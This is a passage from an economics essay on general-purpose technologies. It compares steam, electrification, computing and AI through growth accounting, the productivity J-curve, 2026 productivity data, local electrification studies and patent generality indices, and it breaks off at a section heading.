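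The evidence for computing is mixed. In the 1990s, but not in the 1980s, American TFP growth was concentrated in industries that used a lot of information technology. This could be a sign of spillovers, but estimates of the national residual change too much between versions to confirm it. Crafts reports that in Oliner and Sichel's original figures, the productivity growth that came from neither capital nor the makers of information technology rose from 0.69 percentage points in 1991–95 to 0.98 in 1996–99. In their update, which covered two more years, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

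TFP growth can be negative, since it also reflects changes unrelated to technology. Crafts cites estimates that TFP in Africa fell by 0.5 percent a year between 1960 and 1994. This was probably because firms were using their workers and machines less efficiently, rather than because they were forgetting how to produce things.

### Contribution and counterfactual

Growth accounting measures how much a technology contributed to growth, not how much slower growth would have been without it. Suppose a mill owner in 1860 spends £1,000 on a steam engine. Growth accounting counts the output from the engine as steam's contribution. Without steam, the owner might have spent the £1,000 on a better waterwheel or more looms, which would have produced some of that output anyway.

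A social saving leaves out the capital contribution for this reason. Robert Fogel reasoned that money invested in railways earned a normal return and could have earned the same elsewhere. Railways therefore made the country richer only to the extent that they moved goods with fewer resources. Crafts shows that, if input prices stay the same and competition keeps prices equal to costs, the social saving corresponds to the TFP part of growth accounting:

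social saving ÷ GDP = (proportional rise in TFP) × (sales of the new service ÷ GDP)

Suppose again that a unit of freight costs 3 by canal and 2 by rail, railways carry 40 units and national income is 1,000. Railways use a third fewer resources per unit than canals, so their TFP is 50 percent higher. Their sales are 80, or 8 percent of national income. Multiplying the 50 percent TFP gain by this 8 percent share gives 4 percent of national income, the same as the social-saving formula.

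There is also a reason to include the capital, since new technology helps keep the return on investment from falling. Without steam, the mill owner's £1,000 might have earned less, so part of the engine's return may be a benefit of the invention.

Crafts thinks many economists would expect the answer to lie between the two methods' estimates. Very large investments, such as those in railways, would probably have earned less elsewhere. But new technology leads firms to scrap old equipment that would otherwise have stayed in use, and growth accounting does not subtract this loss from the technology's contribution. Estimating how much slower growth would have been without the technology requires a model of what people would have invested in instead.

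The comparison between steam and computing depends heavily on the method. If only TFP growth is counted, steam contributed 0.21 points a year in 1850–70 and information technology 0.27 points in 1974–90. Crafts says that his main conclusions about steam hold on this measure, and computing remains slightly ahead. But the gap of 0.06 points is smaller than his estimate of how much quality-adjusted prices added to computing's TFP contribution. Computing's lead becomes clear only in 1991–95, when information technology contributed 0.41 points.

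## Delayed gains: factory electrification, computers and AI

American factories used electric motors for about 35 years before their productivity surged in the 1920s. Computers were common in offices well before productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. In 1990 the economist Paul David used the delay in gains from electrification to explain the delay in gains from computers, and many people now apply his argument to AI. His argument is good but easy to misuse, because a technology that will never raise productivity can produce the same weak figures in its early years.

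### From line shafts to single motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

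Electricity changed this arrangement in three stages:

1. **One motor replaced the engine.** At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The power came from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed as it was.
2. **Each group of machines got its own motor.** General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in total. A department could switch off its motor when it had no work. Engineers called this group drive.
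3. **Each machine got its own motor.** This was unit drive. It needed no line shafts, so firms could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was at most about 3 percent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 percent of total costs. Better layouts mattered much more. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that they had often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Satisfied customers were probably more likely to report their results, so these gains may not have been typical.

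### Why the surge came in the 1920s

Firms took a long time to adopt unit drive despite its advantages. David's main explanation, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, is that it did not pay to replace factories designed for steam or water power while they still worked. Unit drive also required many motors, and their total capacity was often five to seven times as large as under group drive. This was because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while a group-drive motor had to handle only the average load of its machines plus a safety margin.

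David and Wright add that electricity from utilities became much cheaper, after inflation, only from about 1914–17. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design for electricity from the start.

The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing with David and Wright's electric share for 1919. The two productivity columns are set to 100 in 1899.

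| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten. The last column also supports David's account. Factories had been getting less output from each unit of capital, partly because many simply added motors to the equipment they already had. In the 1920s output per unit of capital rose, as we would expect if new layouts let firms produce more with less shafting and lighter buildings.

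TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electrification reached nearly every industry, but the end of mass immigration also affected nearly all of them, and David and Wright credit both.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Britain, TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, which David and Wright see as a weaker version of the American pattern. But *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares 108 British industries in 1930 and 1935 and finds at best a moderate link between electricity use and labour productivity. It also finds that factories in Britain, France, Germany and Japan used about as much electricity per worker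 in the mid-1930s as American factories had in 1920.

A defender of David could reply that Britain had therefore only reached the point at which the United States began its surge. That may be right, but it shows how easily someone can excuse a disappointing result by saying the gains are delayed.

### The Solow paradox and the computer boom

Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics became known as the Solow paradox. David replied that it was too early to expect a visible effect. In 1979, computing equipment provided no more than 1.5 percent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment, and by 1990 it provided 13.8 percent. David and Wright estimated that computerisation of the economy in the late 1980s had progressed about as far as factory electrification had at the start of the twentieth century.

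David and Wright also saw a parallel to group drive in how offices adopted computers. Many firms added personal computers to their existing mainframes, often using the new machines as little more than terminals. They did what was easiest first and seldom reorganised the work. Some of the benefits of computers, such as 24-hour airline booking, also did not appear in measured output.

According to Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, output per hour then grew roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, about twice the rate of 1974–90. Growth accounting attributes about half of this to information technology. The boom was over by about 2004.

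David had not predicted a boom, though the timing makes him look prescient. In *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of the argument, he accepted that the analogy had many limitations if taken literally. In 1999, with the boom under way, David and Wright repeated the warning. They thought the history of electricity could show that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not that a surge had to come, or when.

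### The productivity J-curve

David's account explains why gains arrive late. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why measured productivity may fall first.

Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a computer as investment. If its staff then spend six months redesigning their work around the computer, statisticians count the hours but mostly miss the better procedures and new skills those hours produced, so productivity looks too low. Later, the procedures and skills help produce goods that statisticians do count. Because statisticians never recorded the procedures and skills as capital, productivity growth then looks too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a letter J.

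If measured labour and capital stay the same, the relationship simplifies to:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − (increase in yearly unmeasured investment ÷ output) + (increase in output from unmeasured capital ÷ output)

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with a fixed number of workers and machines. For two years, workers spend part of their time redesigning their work, and this effort is worth 4 a year. In the third year they go back to their normal tasks, and the new methods add 2 a year to output.

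| Year | Unmeasured investment | Measured output | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 96 | −4% | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 102 | +6.25% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 102 | 0 | 0 |

True TFP never changes in this example, because the extra 2 a year is just the return on 8 of earlier investment. The official figures would still show a slump and then a boom.

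Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of TFP in the United States at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures once they included unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software. This correction relies on stock prices. They reasoned that if investors value a firm's computers at far more than the firm paid for them, the difference reflects unmeasured assets such as skills and procedures. Stock prices also reflect market power and hopes that may not come true, so the correction could be too large.

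### Telling a delay from a failure

Suppose the redesign in the example had been useless. Workers would have put in the same effort, and measured output would still have been 96 in both years. Output would have differed only in year 3, when it would have returned to 100 instead of reaching 102. No one looking at the figures in year 2 could have told whether the technology was about to succeed or had failed.

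The same problem affects research on jobs. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) found no difference in American hiring or job losses up to early 2026 between industries that were more and less exposed to language models. In their model, a sudden gain in efficiency would cut paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, but the same gain spread over seven years would cut them by only about a quarter of a percent before they recovered. They point out that the lack of a visible effect is consistent both with slow adoption in their model and with AI having no effect on employment.

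Adoption is one kind of evidence that can help before the national figures settle the matter. The electric share of factory power rose from under 5 percent to 25 percent between 1899 and 1909, so firms' spending on motors was rising long before the productivity surge. Such spending is better evidence than a count of people who have tried a technology, because firms tend to stop paying for one that gives them nothing. Still, it mainly shows what buyers expected.

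Spending on reorganisation and training is more useful, because the J-curve formula limits how much growth it can hide. Unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only while that investment is rising. To lower measured growth by one percentage point every year for ten years, it would have to rise by about 1 percent of output each year, reaching 10 percent of output. It would have to rise even faster if earlier investment had started to raise output. Spending on this scale should be noticeable in payrolls, consultants' fees and surveys of how managers use their time. If nobody can find it, the J-curve is a poor explanation for weak growth.

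The best early evidence comes from firms that have used the technology heavily for long enough to finish reorganising. Crocker's manufacturers reported large gains nearly twenty years before the national surge. Firms still reorganising are less informative because the J-curve predicts their productivity will look poor.

There is no firm rule for how long a delay is plausible. The surges began around 1919 and 1995, each about 25 years after the technology reached the one percent share that Jovanovic and Rousseau use as a starting date. But these are only two cases, and both technologies succeeded. A 25-year limit is better than none, but a limit based on adoption would be more useful. The American surge started when electric motors supplied about half of factory power. Once a technology is doing much of the work it is suited to, and firms have had several years to reorganise, there is little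 reason to expect large gains that have not yet appeared.

### AI's measured effect in late 2026

American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which reports official figures published on 5 November. A single quarter is weak evidence, and the first estimate for the previous quarter was 1.4 percent. In manufacturing, the third-quarter figure was 0.3 percent. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

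That is a good rate by recent standards, but it is not new. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculates that growth has averaged 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, as reported in Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Nearly half of that period came before the release of ChatGPT. The economists interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) explained the recent strength without mentioning AI. They said heavy spending by consumers and businesses kept output high, while weak hiring and a slow-growing labour force held down hours worked.

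Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, but later figures give little reason to change it. They nonetheless think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, because it appears to be a general-purpose technology. They base this forecast on the technology's characteristics, and the productivity data do not yet support it.

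Some economists see more evidence of gains from AI. In March 2026, Imas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to the national figures showed signs of such gains. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, estimated AI's effect indirectly because the US national accounts have no separate entry for it. Their main model links AI to higher productivity across industries, but the result is less robust when they change the date at which they assume AI became widespread.

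#### The information sector

FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 percent in the economy as a whole. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Since 2010, output per worker has grown by an average of 7.68 percent a year in the sector and 1.22 percent in the whole economy, so the sector's productivity was already growing quickly but has sped up.

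According to the blog's figures for early 2024, the sector employs only 1.8 percent of American workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so the sector makes up about 7 percent of the economy. Growing 6 percentage points faster than usual would add roughly 0.4 points to national growth, nearly half of the amount by which national growth exceeded its average. If AI caused the speed-up, its effect on the national figures would no longer be trivial.

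It is not clear that it did. The sector includes many of the firms that make and run AI, and a data centre can produce a lot of output with few staff. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that produce AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from selling AI instead of using it. Those sales add to growth, but they do not show that AI has made its customers more productive. Similar gains in law, insurance or accounting would be much stronger evidence.

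#### A smaller boom or an early stage

Frey expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did. A spreadsheet could spread a user's mistakes, but it did the arithmetic correctly. AI can make convincing mistakes of its own, so someone who knows the subject has to check its work. Frey calls the time spent checking a verification tax, which has to be subtracted from the time saved in producing a draft. He cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14 percent more productive, and a trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects became about 19 percent slower.

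He also questions the headline figures. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that adjusts for how intensively firms used workers and machines grew by only 0.2 percent over the year.

Frey is right that checking takes time and effort, which people often overlook. But the programmers in the trial used tools from early 2025, and AI models can now complete much longer programming tasks. His remedy, which includes audit trails and clear standards for checking, is also the kind of complementary innovation that took factories decades to develop. His argument implies a delay if firms can make checking quick and easy, and a permanently smaller boom if they can't.

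Furman is more optimistic. He thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, only about a thirtieth of all the growth in that time. But most of the gain must have come after late 2022, which would make it about 0.14 points a year since then. He expects growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, and rejects forecasts of 10 percent.

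Furman's reasoning is close to the J-curve argument. Some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have seen no gains yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not used it on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Furman expects the others to catch up, even if the models do not improve further.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, sees no AI miracle in the same economy. Speaking before the strong third quarter, he told Feng that TFP growth did not explain the rise in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and that by his calculations TFP fell in 2026. Even if he is right, the J-curve predicts a fall in measured TFP at this stage, so his figures cannot refute Furman, but they do not support him either.

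The evidence on adoption favours the view that AI's gains are delayed. Fruits and Stout (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet at a similar stage. But Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey report in which 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on overall earnings. Small national gains are unsurprising when so few firms use AI intensively.

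There is less evidence of unmeasured investment. Furman's struggling firms are an example, but he does not say how much they spend. The enormous spending on data centres does not count as unmeasured, because the national accounts already include buildings and chips. To hide half a percentage point of growth in one year, firms would have had to increase their unmeasured spending on AI that year by half a percent of the economy's output. Until someone measures this spending, slow and shallow adoption is a better explanation for the small gains than the J-curve.

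Waiting until the late 2040s for AI's gains, in line with the earlier delays of about 25 years, seems too long for a technology that reached so many people within two years. Rewriting procedures and retraining staff may still be slow, but firms do not have to wait for old factories to wear out. If most large firms rely on AI for much of their routine office work by the early 2030s, and output per hour is still growing at about 1.5 percent a year five years later, a delay will no longer be a convincing explanation for the lack of faster growth.

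## Comparisons between places that got electricity or the internet earlier and later

National figures for the 1920s mix the effects of factory electrification with those of everything else that changed in that decade. Comparing places within one country avoids part of this problem. If the grid reached one county ten years before it reached a similar one, both counties still went through the same wars, recessions and immigration laws, so electricity may explain why they grew at different rates. The usual calculation is:

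estimated effect = change in places that got the technology early − change in places that got it late

Economists use a method called difference in differences, which compares how much places that got the technology earlier changed with how much places that got it later changed. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the technology. This is often untrue because power companies prefer to build where they expect growth. Researchers therefore look for cases where the electricity grid or an internet cable arrived for reasons unrelated to a place's expected growth.

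### American farms

Fewer than 10 percent of American farms had electricity in 1930, and nearly all had it by 1960. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) studied 2,162 rural counties during and after this expansion. More than 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960, and farms near a new plant tended to get electricity sooner. Power companies chose the sites mainly for access to fuel, cooling water and city customers. Rural customers used less than a tenth of a typical plant's output, so companies had little reason to build one for them.

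Between 1930 and 1960, counties that gained a nearby power plant kept more of their farm population than other counties in the same state, and their farms earned more. But total employment hardly changed, because manufacturing lost about as many jobs as farming gained. Local incomes did not change noticeably either.

Land and house prices did rise, which suggests that people valued electricity even though it did not raise their incomes. Lewis and Severnini use these prices to estimate that the average farm household would have given up 24 percent of its annual income to get electricity. About 60 percent of the benefit came from better living conditions at home and the rest from more productive farming. By these estimates, extending the grid was worth the cost even where a mile of line served fewer than four farms.

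The 24 percent figure depends on a large extrapolation. Being ten miles closer to a plant raised farmland values by only about 0.45 percent and the share of farms with electricity by about 0.34 percentage points. Dividing the first number by the second implies that connecting every farm would have more than doubled the value of the land. A small error in either number would change the result a lot.

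Lewis and Severnini also followed the counties until 2000. They compared counties where the distance to the nearest power plant fell sharply in the 1930s with counties where it fell in the 1940s and 1950s. The two groups had similar trends before 1930. By 2000, the early counties had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs than the late ones.

By then, both groups had had electricity for about forty years, so having it was no longer an advantage. Lewis and Severnini think that early growth attracted further growth. Near cities, the early counties became suburbs, and houses replaced farmland. In remote areas, farming expanded, and employment in shops and other local businesses grew with it.

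### American factories

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied manufacturing in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. In the early years, sending electricity over long distances was expensive or impossible, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had a big advantage. But a county with a river suited to hydroelectric power might also have had better transport or more experienced manufacturers.

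To deal with this, Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with industries in the same county that had used little. A general advantage of the county would have helped both kinds, whereas cheap electricity should have helped the heavy power users more. They then checked whether the gap between the two kinds widened more within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant than farther away.

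By 1900, labour productivity in industries that used a lot of power was already growing faster near the power plants. By 1920, proximity to a plant had increased these industries' productivity growth by about 10 percent relative to industries that used little power. Within ten years of getting electricity, the power-intensive industries near the plants had also invested in more machinery. They employed a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a larger share of low-skilled workers. Employment grew where firms were small but not where they were large, perhaps because large firms faced less competition and could keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices and selling more.

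These results seem to conflict with Paul David's account, in which factories needed decades to reorganise. But when Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, ignoring location, they also found long delays. They argue that the gains came quickly wherever factories had cheap power, but at first few factories had it. If electricity raises productivity by 10 percent in a tenth of all factories, the national average rises by only 1 percent.

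David and Wright also thought the falling price of power mattered, and the new evidence makes price look more important and slow reorganisation less important. Slow reorganisation could still have mattered, because firms far from hydroelectric plants may have had older buildings or less experienced managers as well as more expensive power.

### Kenyan households

Random assignment is the most reliable way to make two groups alike. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) used it with Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*. They selected 2,289 households in 150 communities, all without electricity and within 600 metres of a transformer. A connection normally cost $398. They offered it free in 25 randomly chosen communities, for $171 in another 25 and for $284 in another 25. The remaining 75 got no discount.

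Nearly every household accepted a free connection, but 24 percent paid $171 and about 7 percent paid $284. Lee and colleagues estimate from these choices that a connection was worth $147 to the average household. Supplying one cost $739 when the whole community joined, which is the cheapest way to do it.

Lee and colleagues surveyed the households about 16 and 32 months after they got electricity. They found no meaningful effect on assets, consumption, health or children's test scores. People with a connection worked somewhat longer hours and said they were more satisfied with their lives, though the researchers suspect that some may have been trying to please the interviewer.

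One obvious reason is that the households hardly used the electricity. By the second survey, newly connected homes used 10.8 kilowatt-hours a month, while neighbours who had bought connections before the experiment used about 70. In their study of American farms, Lewis and Severnini use a figure of 3,854 kilowatt-hours a year for an average household, about 30 times what the new Kenyan customers used.

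Masselus (2024) found much the same in 41 Rwandan communities up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half of the households still had no connection, and those with one used little electricity and did not use more as the years passed. So although 32 months may be too short for a family to save up for appliances or start a business, lack of time does not convincingly explain the results in Rwanda.

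### Indian villages

*Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) studied a much larger programme. In 2005 India's government began extending and improving the grid in more than 400,000 villages. In the first phase, only villages with a neighbourhood of at least 300 people qualified. Villages just above and just below this limit are much alike, so Burlig and Preonas compared them. They also compared districts that joined the programme early with those that joined later, which let them study villages of all sizes.

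The programme connected about 14 percent of the households without electricity in the early districts. After three to five years, it had not noticeably raised spending per person. Burlig and Preonas could rule out an increase of more than 2 percent in places near the 300-person limit.

Most of these households still had no electricity, so the study also estimated what would have happened if everyone had got it. In smaller villages, with a median of about 1,000 people, the results rule out an increase in spending of more than 30 percent. In larger ones, with a median of about 2,000, the best estimate was that spending would almost double, but the data are consistent with anything from a 40 percent fall to a tripling.

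Burlig and Preonas therefore also valued the benefits based on how much electricity newly connected households used. The table shows the resulting annual return on the investment over 20 years. The costs per household are based on the programme's standard costs of 1.8 million rupees per village plus 2,200 rupees per household, assuming five people per household.

| Village population | Cost per household (rupees) | Annual return |
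|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 32,000 | 0% |
| 1,000 | about 11,000 | 13% |
| 2,000 | about 7,000 | 33% |

Governments and development banks often require a return of 10 to 12 percent, so the investment was clearly worthwhile only in the largest of these villages. Much of the difference arose because more households there shared the fixed cost. New customers in larger villages also used more electricity, and in villages of more than 3,000 people the number of firms grew by about 10 percent. Burlig and Preonas found no such growth in small villages, perhaps because a new workshop or mill there would have had too few customers.

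The difference in size may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. According to Burlig and Preonas, the studies that found large benefits looked at South African communities of roughly 1,200 people, or at whole Brazilian counties or Indian states. The Kenyan villages averaged only 535 people.

### Appliances, credit and reliable power

American farmers got much more from electricity than Kenyan ones partly because they could buy appliances and machines. From 1934 the federal government helped rural families borrow cheaply for wiring and appliances. By 1960 American farms used more than 100 types of electric machine, including milking machines that halved milking time. In the Kenyan experiment, each household got one light socket and two power outlets, and most people in the area lived on less than $1,000 a year.

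Lack of credit explains part of the low demand in Kenya. When Lee and colleagues asked households whether they would hypothetically pay $171 for a connection, 58 percent said yes. Only 27 percent said yes if they had to pay within six weeks, close to the 24 percent who paid in the real experiment. But households that got a free connection did not become noticeably better off, so price was not the only obstacle.

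Another was unreliable power. Over 14 months, 19 percent of the Kenyan transformers had at least one long blackout, and these lasted four months on average. Reliability seems to matter most where people have other uses for electricity. For a village of 2,000 people, Burlig and Preonas estimate a return of 75 percent in Indian districts with at least ten hours of power a day, compared with 33 percent in India as a whole. For a village of 1,000, they estimate a return of 13 percent in both cases.

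Cheap power can make supply less reliable. The Indian state of Bihar subsidizes about 80 percent of the average cost of electricity. *The Consequences of Treating Electricity as a Right* (Burgess 2020) argues that such policies lead to poor supply, which holds back the growth they are meant to encourage.

Lee and colleagues simulated how the balance of costs and benefits of electrification in Kenya would change if incomes or electricity use grew, households could borrow, transformers stopped failing, connections took less time and contractors stopped overcharging. No single improvement made the benefits exceed the costs, but all of them together did, by $83 to $166 per household depending on the method. The simulation uses optimistic assumptions, but its results fit their later review, *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2020), which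 concludes that household access to electricity is not enough by itself.

### The internet

*The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) found that the internet helped remote places in the United States less than others. Many people in the 1990s had expected it to help remote places most, because firms there could now reach distant customers cheaply. The paper compared wage growth between 1995 and 2000 with local firms' investment in advanced internet technology, such as systems for trading with suppliers and customers online. The two were strongly related in only 6 percent of counties and seemed unrelated elsewhere.

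In a working paper, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009) identify 163 counties that were already doing well. These counties had more than 150,000 people and were in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in industries that used a lot of information technology. Advanced internet technology accounted for more than half of the difference in wage growth between these counties and the rest.

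Firms chose whether to invest, so this study is further from an experiment than the ones on electricity. Something else could have raised both investment and wages. Forman and colleagues reduce this risk with several statistical checks and show that the relationship began in 1996, just as businesses were starting to use the internet. But the technology boom of the late 1990s began around the same time and probably favoured the same counties, so it could still account for some of the relationship.

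Rural firms were slightly more likely than urban ones to use email and web browsing in 2000, according to data on 86,879 American workplaces discussed by Agrawal and colleagues. Firms in big cities were more likely to use the advanced systems, which required skilled staff to install and run. Agrawal and colleagues cite a similar result for electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health technology workers tended to cut their costs several years after adopting the records, while hospitals without such workers nearby still had higher costs after six years.

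Poorer places can also gain, as Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen found in a 2019 study of Africa. They looked at what happened as undersea cables gradually brought fast internet to places already on the land network. Employment rose there, including among less educated workers, and few of the jobs seemed to have moved from elsewhere.

AI use is also uneven. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that people in Singapore used Anthropic's Claude models 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, while people in Nigeria used them 0.2 times as much. These figures cover one company's product and measure use, so they do not show who has become more productive. But AI does not need a local hydroelectric plant, so uneven gains are more likely to come from a shortage of skills or money to use it well than from distance from the supply.

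### From local differences to a national effect

Even a perfect comparison between places does not show a technology's effect on the whole country. Suppose places with a new technology grow by 3 percent, places without it grow by 1 percent, and each group makes up half of the economy. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points and national growth is 2 percent, but at least three different histories could produce these figures.

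| What the technology did | Growth in both groups without it | Effect on national growth |
|---|---|---|
| Created new activity only in places that had it | 1% | +1 point |
| Drew existing activity away from places without it | 2% | None |
| Helped both groups, but helped places that had it more | 0% | +2 points |

In the second case, firms only moved. The comparison counts each move twice, as a gain for one place and a loss for the other, although the country is no richer. In the third case, people without the technology also benefited, for example by buying cheaper goods from electrified factories. The comparison misses this shared gain because it subtracts one group's growth from the other's.

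The long-run results for American counties probably reflect a lot of movement between places. The extra 15 percent of people in the early counties by 2000 must have come largely from elsewhere, or been born to people who did. Some of them may have become more productive by living closer together, but the comparison does not measure how many or by how much. Lewis and Severnini describe the result as a change in where economic activity took place, which is a more cautious claim than saying that national growth sped up.

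Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries within counties, so their factory study leaves out any benefit that all of a county's industries shared, and any effect electricity had on an industry across the whole country. Their 10 percent is therefore the extra gain for power-intensive industries near cheap power. The total effect of electricity on manufacturing could be larger or smaller.

Lee and colleagues looked for some of these effects directly by surveying 1,328 Kenyan households outside the original sample. They found no clear benefit from living near newly connected neighbours, although the estimates were imprecise. This kind of survey can detect benefits within a village but not changes in national prices or wages. To include those changes, economists need a model of trade and migration between places, like those used to estimate the effects of American railways, and the results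 depend on the model's assumptions.

Local comparisons are much better at showing where a technology matters. Electricity was worth a great deal to American farm families who could borrow to buy appliances, but in Rwandan villages most people's lives had changed little up to ten years after the grid arrived. Both results can be correct, so the claim that electricity is transformative is too general to test unless it specifies the place and what else people there had, such as appliances, credit, a reliable supply and enough customers for new businesses.

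## Patent evidence on which technologies are general

Comparisons between places can show what a technology did for the people who had it, but not whether it led to inventions in other industries. The theory of general-purpose technologies depends mostly on those inventions. Economists have looked for them in American patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on.

An inventor cannot claim anything that an earlier patent already covers, so applicants must disclose the relevant earlier work they know about. A patent examiner makes the final decision on citations. If patents for ovens, trains and hospital equipment all cite the same electric switch, the switch was probably useful in many fields.

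### The generality index

The usual measure of this breadth is the generality index. Economists calculate what share of a patent's later citations comes from each technical class in the patent office's filing system. They square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from one:

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If the citations come evenly from four classes, each share is 0.25. The squared shares add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, so the index is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

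| Where 100 later citations come from | Generality |
|---|---|
| All from one class | 0 |
| 70 from one class, 10 from each of three others | 0.48 |
| 25 from each of four classes | 0.75 |
| 5 from each of twenty classes | 0.95 |

A patent with only two citations cannot score more than 0.5 on the generality index, however useful it was. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, correct for this by multiplying the score by N ÷ (N − 1), where N is the number of citations. Two citations from different classes then give a score of 1. The correction removes the bias on average, but the scores of rarely cited patents are still erratic.

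A bigger problem is that the index treats any two classes as equally far apart, although the American system splits one large area of chemistry into many classes and gives some areas of physics only one. A chemical patent with citations spread evenly over four of these neighbouring classes scores 0.75, but it would score 0 if the patent office merged them.

### A search for general-purpose patents

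Trajtenberg, one of the two economists who introduced the term, worked with Bronwyn Hall to test whether patent data alone could identify general-purpose technologies. They took the 780 most-cited patents from the nearly three million granted in the United States between 1967 and 1999. They expected a general-purpose technology's patents to be cited often and from many fields, to set off a burst of patenting in those fields, and perhaps to keep attracting citations for longer than usual.

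These signs pointed to different technologies. The patents with the highest generality were mostly in chemicals, and those with the longest citation lags were in older, slow-moving fields such as packaging. Rapid growth in patenting pointed to computing and communications.

Hall and Trajtenberg therefore combined three criteria. A patent had to be in the top fifth of the 780 for its own generality, for the generality of the patents that cited it, and for the growth of its class over the next five years. They applied these criteria using five ways of classifying patents, and 20 patents qualified under at least one. Eighteen were in information and communication technology, including seven for object-oriented or windows-based software and four for internet commerce and communication. The other two were for a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment, and for absorbable surgical stitches.

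They called this a qualified success, because it matched their view of what the general-purpose technology of the 1980s and 1990s was. If the three criteria were unrelated, about 6 of the 780 patents would meet all of them by chance under each classification, so finding 20 is not impressive in itself. It is more striking that so many were in one field, but the growth criterion probably explains much of this, since the fastest-growing classes were mostly in computing. Some of that growth was also strategic, as when semiconductor firms built up large collections of patents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

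A highly cited patent need not be the source of the technology in the patents that cite it. The Freeny patent, one of the 20, was filed in 1983, long before online shopping. It was later used effectively in claims against Microsoft and Apple, but Hall and Trajtenberg doubt that it was originally meant for internet commerce. They think such patents are symptoms of a general-purpose technology spreading.

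### Electricity's low scores

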